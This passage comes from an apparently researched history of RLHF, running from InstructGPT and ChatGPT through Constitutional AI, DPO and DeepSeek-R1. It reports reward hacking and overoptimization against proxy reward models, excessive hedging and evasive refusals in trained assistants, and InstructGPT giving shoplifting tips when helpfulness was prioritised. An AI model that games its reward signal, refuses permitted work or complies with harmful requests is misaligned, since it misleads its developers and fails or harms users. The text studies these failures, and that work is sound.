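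The work now looked ready for practical use, and some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over the team.

### Better scores, worse summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when training optimises too strongly against the reward model. They trained a series of policies on an earlier version of their reward model, using a different KL penalty for each, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

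Light training improved the summaries. With more training, labellers liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more, a failure called overoptimization. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting model, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models. Since the KL divergence is an average logarithm, a typical summary from that policy was e^250, or roughly 10^108, times more probable than under the starting model. The labellers' comparisons contained few summaries remotely like that.

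Smaller tests showed what kinds of errors could be exploited. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. Researchers also added "What should I do?" to the end of summaries from a Reddit forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the altered summary higher 66% of the time. The question had usually been appropriate in the training data, which was full of relationship advice. The larger model mostly got these cases right.

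Too much optimisation also lowered quality when the reward was not learned. The team optimised ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked earlier than with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

### A formula for overoptimization

Tracing the whole curve takes a great many human judgments, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then trained policies using the proxies and tracked the policies' gold scores.

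Their formula uses d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score is approximately

R(d) = d (a − b log d)

with the starting model's score set to 0. (Gao and colleagues write α and β for a and b. Their β has nothing to do with the price of the KL penalty.) The constant a describes how quickly training pays off at first, and b how quickly the benefit runs out.

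The gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the gold score is 0.57 at a KL divergence of 9, peaks at 0.74 when the divergence is about 55, and falls back to 0, its value before training, at about 403. Beyond that, the policy is worse than the model it started from, even though the proxy's score is still rising.

The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The model writes n replies, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The curve for this method is d(a − bd). The researchers chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

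A developer who has fitted a and b can therefore estimate how far to train before overoptimization lowers quality, but the formula doesn't predict what the bad replies will look like. R(d) would be the same whether they were too long or ended in unwanted requests for advice.

Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely did better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, and the gold score for a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence as for one with 1.2 billion.

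Another result fits poorly with the usual account of the KL penalty. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with the penalty as without it. The penalty only made the policy stop sooner, as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

The fall in the gold score suggests the same problem as with the Pong agents of 2017: the proxy is systematically wrong about replies unlike those it was trained on. If the proxy were just the true reward plus well-behaved random noise, picking replies with high proxy scores would partly select for noise, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. A systematic error can make it fall. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

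If that is right, fresh comparisons should help, as they did in 2017. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds b d log k to the final gold score. In the invented example, four rounds would raise the score at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to about 1.76. Gao and colleagues did not test this formula, and they expect it to fail when the rounds are very short.

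The setup can't reproduce the copying problem of 2019, because the gold model is right by definition. Real labellers can reward something the researchers don't want, and in 2019 even a perfect proxy would have learned the labellers' preference for copied sentences.

### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. Quality, judged by GPT-4 instead of people, again rose and then fell, so removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this curve well, but a quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The evidence for the rise and fall therefore seems stronger than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

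Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and also explain the initial rise. If the true rewards of possible replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n random replies beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log n). Picking that reply produces a KL divergence of about log n. A KL divergence of K can therefore allow a gain of at most about σ√(2K), which is why the square root of the KL divergence is a natural unit.

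The number of comparisons sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and in this simplified model they carry no information about any others. The policy can't do better than picking the best of those 2M, however far it moves. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this second limit by only about 40%.

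Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although log M without the square root did about as well for the smallest proxies. The theory gives a ceiling but does not predict how steeply quality falls once training goes too far. The researchers selected or reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and used no human labels, so the rule still needs testing on RLHF as companies practise it.

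## InstructGPT and ChatGPT, 2022

The summarisation models of 2020 did one job, but OpenAI's customers wanted help with nearly anything that involves text. They reached GPT-3 through the company's API, which let their software send text to the model and receive a continuation. They used the model for Facebook adverts, baby names and rap lyrics based on the news.

Like other base models, GPT-3 often continued a request instead of carrying it out. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike gave the example of asking it to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 responded with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, which his team built from GPT-3, answered that people had gone to the Moon, taken pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

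Leike led the project with Ryan Lowe. The other primary authors were Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Xu Jiang, Diogo Almeida, Carroll Wainwright, Pamela Mishkin and Paul Christiano.

### The three training steps

The team needed example instructions to train a model to follow them, but customers rarely sent any to GPT-3. Labellers wrote the first batch, basing some on the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. The team trained an early model on labellers' answers and released it as a beta version in January 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with models, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. Most of the later prompts came from the Playground.

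The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). About 40 labellers wrote replies to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these replies. Labellers had also written nearly 90% of the prompts. For many of these, a labeller wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the team turned it into several training items by picking different examples each time. Labellers' replies to their own prompts were short, with half at 18 tokens or fewer.

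The team trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. Labellers ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt. Every reply in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model fitted its training examples too closely and predicted new choices less well. Processing all the pairs for a prompt together fixed this overfitting and saved computing time. The team used a final reward model of 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion. A larger reward model might have been more accurate, but its training was unstable and PPO would have needed much more computing power.

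PPO used 31,000 customer prompts without human labels. The policy wrote about 256,000 replies to them, and the reward model scored each one. The team set β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, at 0.02. If one reply's reward is 1 higher than another's, labellers would choose it 73% of the time. According to the formula for the KL optimum, its probability relative to the other reply then grows by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. PPO had only 256,000 replies in which to move toward that optimum. The penalty still mattered, because labellers rated the results poorly when β was 0 or 2.

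Training InstructGPT took little computing power beyond what GPT-3 had already used. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a million billion calculations per second for a day. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, together under 2% of the compute used for GPT-3. In OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), Lowe and Leike suggest that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. This agrees with the formula for the optimum, in which training only reweights replies that the starting model could already give.

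### Whose preferences the model learned

The preferences used to train InstructGPT were first of all those of the labellers, whom OpenAI hired through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have trained the model on human values in general. Nineteen of the labellers answered an anonymous survey. About three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%).

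The researchers' preferences also influenced the training. They wrote the labelling instructions, settled doubtful cases in a chat room, and chose labellers partly by how often the labellers' rankings matched their own, with a rough cutoff of 75%. Customers contributed by supplying the prompts. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees and so favoured those employees' networks.

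Even after this selection, labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To save money, usually only one labeller judged each comparison, so the training data doesn't record where others would have disagreed. The team also hired a separate group who had taken no screening test and labelled none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, which makes it unlikely that the model had learned only the particular preferences of the 40 original labellers. However, the new group came from the same two companies.

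During training, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". One published sample shows the effect of the training priorities. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 wrote a list of unrelated questions, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of tips.

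### Lost skills and PPO-ptx

Early RLHF runs unintentionally lowered the model's scores on standard academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that companies would avoid any safety technique that made their models less capable.

Their remedy was to mix ordinary text prediction back into the reinforcement learning. They called the result PPO-ptx, and unless they state otherwise, "InstructGPT" in their paper means a model trained this way. Its objective is

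expected reward − β KL(π‖ρ) + γ × (average log π(x) over passages x from GPT-3's training data)

The new term grows when the policy gives real passages a higher probability, which is what GPT-3 had originally learned to do. The team set its weight, γ, at 27.8 and used eight passages for every reply the policy wrote. This roughly doubled the training time.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher scores are better, but the tests use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

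| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT caused some of the losses, but PPO caused much larger ones on three of the four tests. PPO-ptx recovered most of the losses and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

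As an alternative, the team tried a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising β to 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the lost skills did not fully return. A likely reason is that the penalty only applies to replies to customers' prompts. If a change in the weights damages French translation but barely alters those replies, the penalty hardly increases.

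These losses are an unforeseen effect of training. The formula for the KL optimum does not account for them because it leaves out the weights that different prompts share. The SFT column suggests that any further training on a narrow set of tasks can cause similar damage.

The fix had its own side effects. In one test, the models faced misleading questions, with an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless they were certain. An automatic grader judged 94% of the largest PPO model's answers truthful, but only 61% of the PPO-ptx model's. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the added text can make unwanted behaviour more likely if it contains many examples of that behaviour.

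### What changed for users

Labellers preferred replies from the smallest InstructGPT model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to replies from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time.

GPT-3 does better with a good prompt, so the researchers also compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 that received a few examples of instruction-following before each request. Lowe and Almeida held a contest to find the best examples, each spending an hour experimenting with GPT-3. Almeida won because the reward model scored GPT-3's responses higher with his examples. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with Almeida's prompt 71% of the time.

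InstructGPT was also more predictable in an everyday sense. It attempted the right task more often and followed explicit limits more reliably, such as a request for two paragraphs or fewer. On closed-domain tasks, where the answer should use only information in the prompt, it made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

A results table in OpenAI's blog post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) separately. The table gives a slightly lower rate of invented facts for InstructGPT than the InstructGPT paper does.

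| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, closed-domain tasks | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

The SFT model made up facts less than half as often as InstructGPT. The whole improvement over GPT-3 came from imitating labellers, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it. Perhaps the SFT model made up less because its answers were shorter, like the ones it had learned from. Putting helpfulness first during training may also have contributed, since a fuller answer can look more helpful even when part of it is false.

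On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the gain came entirely from the later training. But Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin pointed out that automatic grading had exaggerated the gain. Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain measured by human graders as small but significant.

How toxic InstructGPT's language was depended on the request. Without special instructions, the largest InstructGPT and GPT-3 models had nearly the same toxicity score (0.23). A request to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's score to 0.20 and left GPT-3's unchanged. A request for the most biased and offensive language possible raised GPT-3's score to 0.29 and InstructGPT's to 0.40. The SFT model barely responded to that request (0.26), so InstructGPT's compliance seems to come from the reinforcement learning. This is easy to foresee, because the labellers had put helpfulness first.

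Social bias hardly changed. The researchers gave the models pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and calculated how evenly each model split its probability between the two. They measured this by entropy, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. On the pronoun test, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.74 bits (equivalent to a split of about 79 to 21). The average was 0.50 after SFT (89 to 11), 0.62 after plain PPO, and 0.74 again with PPO-ptx.

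On this test, SFT made the model more certain than PPO did, and adding pretraining text undid the change. So whether InstructGPT looks more or less varied than its base model here depends on parts of post-training that are not RLHF.

### Frogs, socks and a pumpkin

More than 96% of the training data was in English, yet InstructGPT could often follow instructions in other languages. Asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English but kept calling its heroine "the groda", the Swedish word for frog. The researchers were pleased that the model had learned something general about following instructions, but they could not have predicted from the training objective that this ability would extend to Swedish, or that it would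 do so only partly.

OpenAI's researchers were better able to explain InstructGPT's excessive hedging. One prompt asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin was a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed the weight of the cannonball and several other factors before adding that the pumpkin might be obliterated.

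Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions were partly to blame for the hedging. They had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, or admitting what one doesn't know. Labellers may therefore have favoured replies that hedged, which the reward model then learned to score highly and PPO trained the policy to produce. The copied Reddit summaries of 2019 probably had a similar cause. In both cases the model did what labellers had rewarded, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

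The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the instructions and retraining. They also reported no count of hedged answers before and after PPO, so some of the hedging may have come from the labellers' written replies.

In another sample, InstructGPT hedged and also accepted a false premise. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it said that there was no clear answer, but that there were many theories. The researchers attributed the second fault to the training data, which contained few prompts with false premises and so gave the model little practice at rejecting them.

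### What OpenAI disclosed about ChatGPT

InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's API in January 2022. OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that the deployed versions had learned from the same human feedback as the models in the paper, using a "similar but slightly different training method" that it promised to describe later. The footnote became important when people tried to explain the odd outputs of one deployed model, text-davinci-002.

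OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT at the end of November as a free research preview. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. For SFT, human trainers wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues.

To collect training data for the reward model, trainers talked to the chatbot. OpenAI then picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them. It then fine-tuned the model with PPO, and repeated the process several times. OpenAI did not disclose the number of trainers or conversations, the size of the model, or the labelling instructions, so outsiders know much less about ChatGPT's training than about InstructGPT's.

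ChatGPT corrected at least some false premises that InstructGPT accepted, because of either its new data or its new base model. OpenAI asked both models about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT's response described him as very excited to be there. ChatGPT's response noted that he died in 1506 and offered to imagine the visit anyway.

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it listed the model's faults and attributed some of them to its training. The model was wordy and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. OpenAI said this happened because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and because training had overoptimized against the reward model.

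ChatGPT also gave false answers that sounded plausible. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. Training on human-written examples also caused a problem, because the ideal answer depends on the model's knowledge, while trainers can only write from their own. If a trainer writes a correct answer to a question the model cannot answer, the example trains the model to sound sure even when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

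Another fault on the list was that ChatGPT's answers varied. It might say it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight change of wording or on another try. OpenAI did not attribute this to RLHF. GPT-3 had also been sensitive to wording, which is why it made sense to hold a contest for the best prompt.

### How much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Its popularity intensified a debate among AI safety researchers about whether RLHF research had done more harm than good, since a technique that makes AI more useful also attracts money to AI. Early in 2023, Christiano defended his work partly by arguing that RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that imitation worked nearly as well.

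Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment.

Christiano gave RLHF much less credit. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for them to try. The underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed until they could chat with it. He expected that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

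Habryka agreed that their disagreement probably depended on this last claim. He thought that good enough dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave developers finer control, especially over the controversial remarks that had ruined earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations specify the desired behaviour more precisely than rankings do, though he accepted that supervised training gives worse results. He blamed the earlier chatbots' failures on weaker base models.

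They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF without the early research. Christiano thought someone would have once it became commercially useful. Habryka objected that among laboratories focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

By OpenAI's own account, RLHF was only one of several differences. ChatGPT also had a newer base model, a new set of dialogues and a free website. OpenAI had already been offering instruction-following models to developers for almost two years, and they had attracted far less attention. This supports Christiano's view that the chat format and easy access were important.

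His claim about supervised training fares less well against the InstructGPT results. In a direct comparison between models with 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns such percentages into differences in reward:

| Labellers' choice | Share | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT over GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
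| InstructGPT over SFT | 73% | 1.02 |
| InstructGPT over GPT-3 with a good prompt | 71% | 0.90 |

If these differences add up as the formula requires, reinforcement learning and the pretraining mix account for about 1.02 of the 1.73, or nearly 60% of the improvement over GPT-3, and SFT accounts for the rest. A good prompt alone gave GPT-3 about half of that improvement. Given the margins of error, SFT and prompting were about equal here, though SFT did better in the paper's wider comparisons. The same labellers supplied preferences for both training and testing, which probably favoured RLHF somewhat, but the separate group of labellers judged the models similarly.

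The supervised data, however, was far from the good dialogues Christiano had in mind. It consisted mostly of very short answers to prompts labellers had made up, many of them variations on a template. Data quality matters for this kind of training. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, and both models did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 labeller-written answers.

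Christiano's other evidence was a comparison between text-davinci-002, which had supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. He had seen tests that suggested a real but modest difference. But text-davinci-002 seems to have learned by imitating model outputs that people had rated highly, so it was also trained using human feedback, but without reinforcement learning. The two models may also have differed in their other training data.

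The InstructGPT results don't support Habryka's argument about control either. The SFT model made up fewer facts than the RLHF model, was about as suitable for customers, and was much less willing to write offensive text on request. This isn't a fair test of his view, because the labellers were rewarding helpfulness rather than restraint. A few weeks later, he cited Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some of its users and which he believed had not had RLHF. He based that belief on an outsider's guess about its training, and another participant thought the chatbot had had poor supervised training.

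The InstructGPT experiments all used GPT-3 as the base model, so they can't show how much of ChatGPT's appeal came from GPT-3.5. They also don't show what supervised training could have achieved if OpenAI had paid its labellers to write excellent conversations instead of ranking replies to 33,000 prompts.

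## Claude, and what replaced human raters after 2022

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes a general assistant that was a forerunner of Claude. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic the year before, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both co-written the 2017 paper on Atari games and robots. Both also worked on the assistant. Jan Leike, who had led the InstructGPT project, later joined Anthropic too.

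### Helpful or harmless

Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, which OpenAI's labellers had weighed together in a single ranking. Anthropic's labellers chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and saw two replies at every turn. In helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any task involving text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply.

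Anthropic mostly let labellers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The labellers' choices matched the researchers' only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. Anthropic's labellers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies containing links that didn't work. The reward model could make similar mistakes. In the worst case the researchers found, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model gave a much higher score to a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors than to a reply that admitted ignorance and suggested Google.

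The two goals also conflicted. A reward model trained on only one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both largely fixed the reward model, but many early policies still gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. To score well on harmlessness, a model only has to recognise a harmful request and decline to answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful. And because labellers had picked the worse reply, the data contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what is wrong with the request and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share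 of helpfulness prompts.

### Weekly updates and the square root of KL

Anthropic began with 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of replies from a model without RLHF. It then added 54,000 comparisons, nearly all for helpfulness, of replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16. It collected the last 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness, over about five weeks, retraining the reward model and the policy roughly once a week and having labellers judge the newest policies.

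To test whether fresh data was better and not just more plentiful, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only the first batch and the other using equal parts of all three. Labellers clearly preferred the second policy. This agrees with the Atari experiments of 2017, where collecting all the comparisons at the start gave poor results.

RLHF tends to narrow a policy's range of replies, which made the weekly collection harder because labellers had less variety to compare. The researchers therefore deployed several versions at once.

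The researchers also found a regularity in the training runs. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. They explain this by looking at small changes to the policy. Write the new policy as

π(y) = ρ(y) (1 + t h(y))

where t is the size of the change and h is its direction, with an average of zero under ρ. Then, for small t,

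gain in expected reward = t × covariance of h and r

KL(π‖ρ) ≈ t² × variance of h / 2

The gain grows with t and the KL divergence with t², so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. If h points in the best direction, towards replies with above-average reward, the gain is σ√(2 KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Aouad and colleagues later derived the same expression as a ceiling.

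Bai and colleagues speculate that the straight line marks where training only shifts probability among existing behaviours, and that departures from it might help to reveal unexpected ones. But the line relates two averages, so it can't show which replies have become more likely. A habit like recommending therapy could presumably develop without bending it. The reward is also only the reward model's score. When the researchers trained separate reward models on two halves of the data and optimised a policy against one of them, the other model's scores were similar at first but lower later in training.

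### A model that judges by written principles

By the end of 2022, Anthropic had replaced its human harmlessness labels with an AI system's judgments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, who described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), wanted an assistant that would explain its objections instead of refusing to engage. They also wanted its training goals to be readable. Nobody can summarise what tens of thousands of comparisons add up to, so they wrote a list of 16 principles, which they called a constitution.

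The first stage, which is supervised, starts with a model trained by RLHF to be helpful, without harmlessness data, and a prompt designed to elicit a harmful reply. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The software then prompts the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and the model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite the reply, the model advises against hacking. The software repeats this critique and revision with principles drawn at random, for a total of four revisions per prompt. The researchers then fine-tune a base model on the revised replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.

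The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. The researchers kept it because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each provoking prompt. A separate model is given both replies and a question, such as which one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give, and assigns a probability to each. If it gives the first reply 70%, the reward model trains towards 70% rather than 100%. The rest follows the usual RLHF procedure.

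The researchers also let the judging model reason in writing before it chose. It then nearly always gave one option a probability close to 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only about 0.4.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied over 40% of the judgments. They had also supplied the feedback used to train the helpful model that wrote the critiques.

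Labellers found the resulting assistant less harmful than the earlier RLHF models at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The test somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the researchers told labellers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one, while the earlier models had learned from comparisons made without that instruction.

Replacing the human raters did not prevent overoptimization. With too much training, the assistant became too harsh with users, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. No person had labelled any harmlessness comparison, so a preference among labellers for being comforted can't explain the reassuring phrases.

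### DPO: comparisons without a reward model

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and solves for the reward in terms of the policy.

1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(y) = β log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) + β log Z.
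2. Subtract the reward of reply B from that of reply A. Both contain the same β log Z, which cancels. This matters because Z is a sum over every possible reply and is very expensive even to estimate.
3. Call the remaining term m(y) = β log( π(y)/ρ(y) ) and put it into the Bradley–Terry formula: P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m_A − m_B))).
4. For each comparison, minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labeller's choice.

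The wine-stain example shows why this works. At the optimum for β = 1, the step-by-step reply had become 3.43 times as probable as at the start, and the cold-water reply 1.26 times. The ratio of these numbers is 2.72, and its natural logarithm is 1, which is the difference between the two rewards. So the rewards can be recovered, up to a constant, from how much the policy's probabilities changed.

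At the start of training, π equals ρ, so every m is zero and the formula gives 50% for every pair. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy has in the wrong order. Without that weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

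The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the rejected reply's probability drops faster. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody compared. The 2024 work on direct alignment algorithms found that DPO can also be overoptimized.

### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, a program can judge an answer better than a person can. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program, such as one that checks whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct. Lambert and his colleagues at the research institute Ai2 named the method in *Tulu 3* (2024), where they used it as the last of three training stages, after SFT and DPO.

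The Chinese company DeepSeek made it the main stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with no SFT. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and software rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had found that policies exploit such models during large-scale training.

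Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), doesn't use PPO's value network. An answer's advantage is the difference between its reward and the average reward of the 16 answers, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, its advantage is nearly +4, so rare successes have a large effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

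On AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It also mixed English and Chinese within one piece of reasoning, which made the text hard to read.

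Training produced these unforeseen effects without using any human judgments of the model's outputs. The language mixing is easy to understand in hindsight, because the reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly lowered performance.

DeepSeek used reward models to train R1 on general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking (raising the score without doing what the designers wanted). The 66,000 comparisons behind the helpfulness model came from another of DeepSeek's language models, DeepSeek-V3, although the company describes the reward models as capturing human preferences. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the replies in random order. The researchers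 also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected replies to avoid rewarding length.

Automatic checks also have drawbacks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists several side effects of training for reasoning, including poorer calibration, fewer admissions of ignorance and a weaker ability to follow instructions. If "I don't know" earns no reward, training encourages the model to guess, whether a person or a program does the scoring.

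### What still counts as RLHF in 2026

Reinforcement learning uses a far larger share of computing power than it did for InstructGPT. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. Much of the growth is in training agents, which practise using tools in about a million simulated environments.

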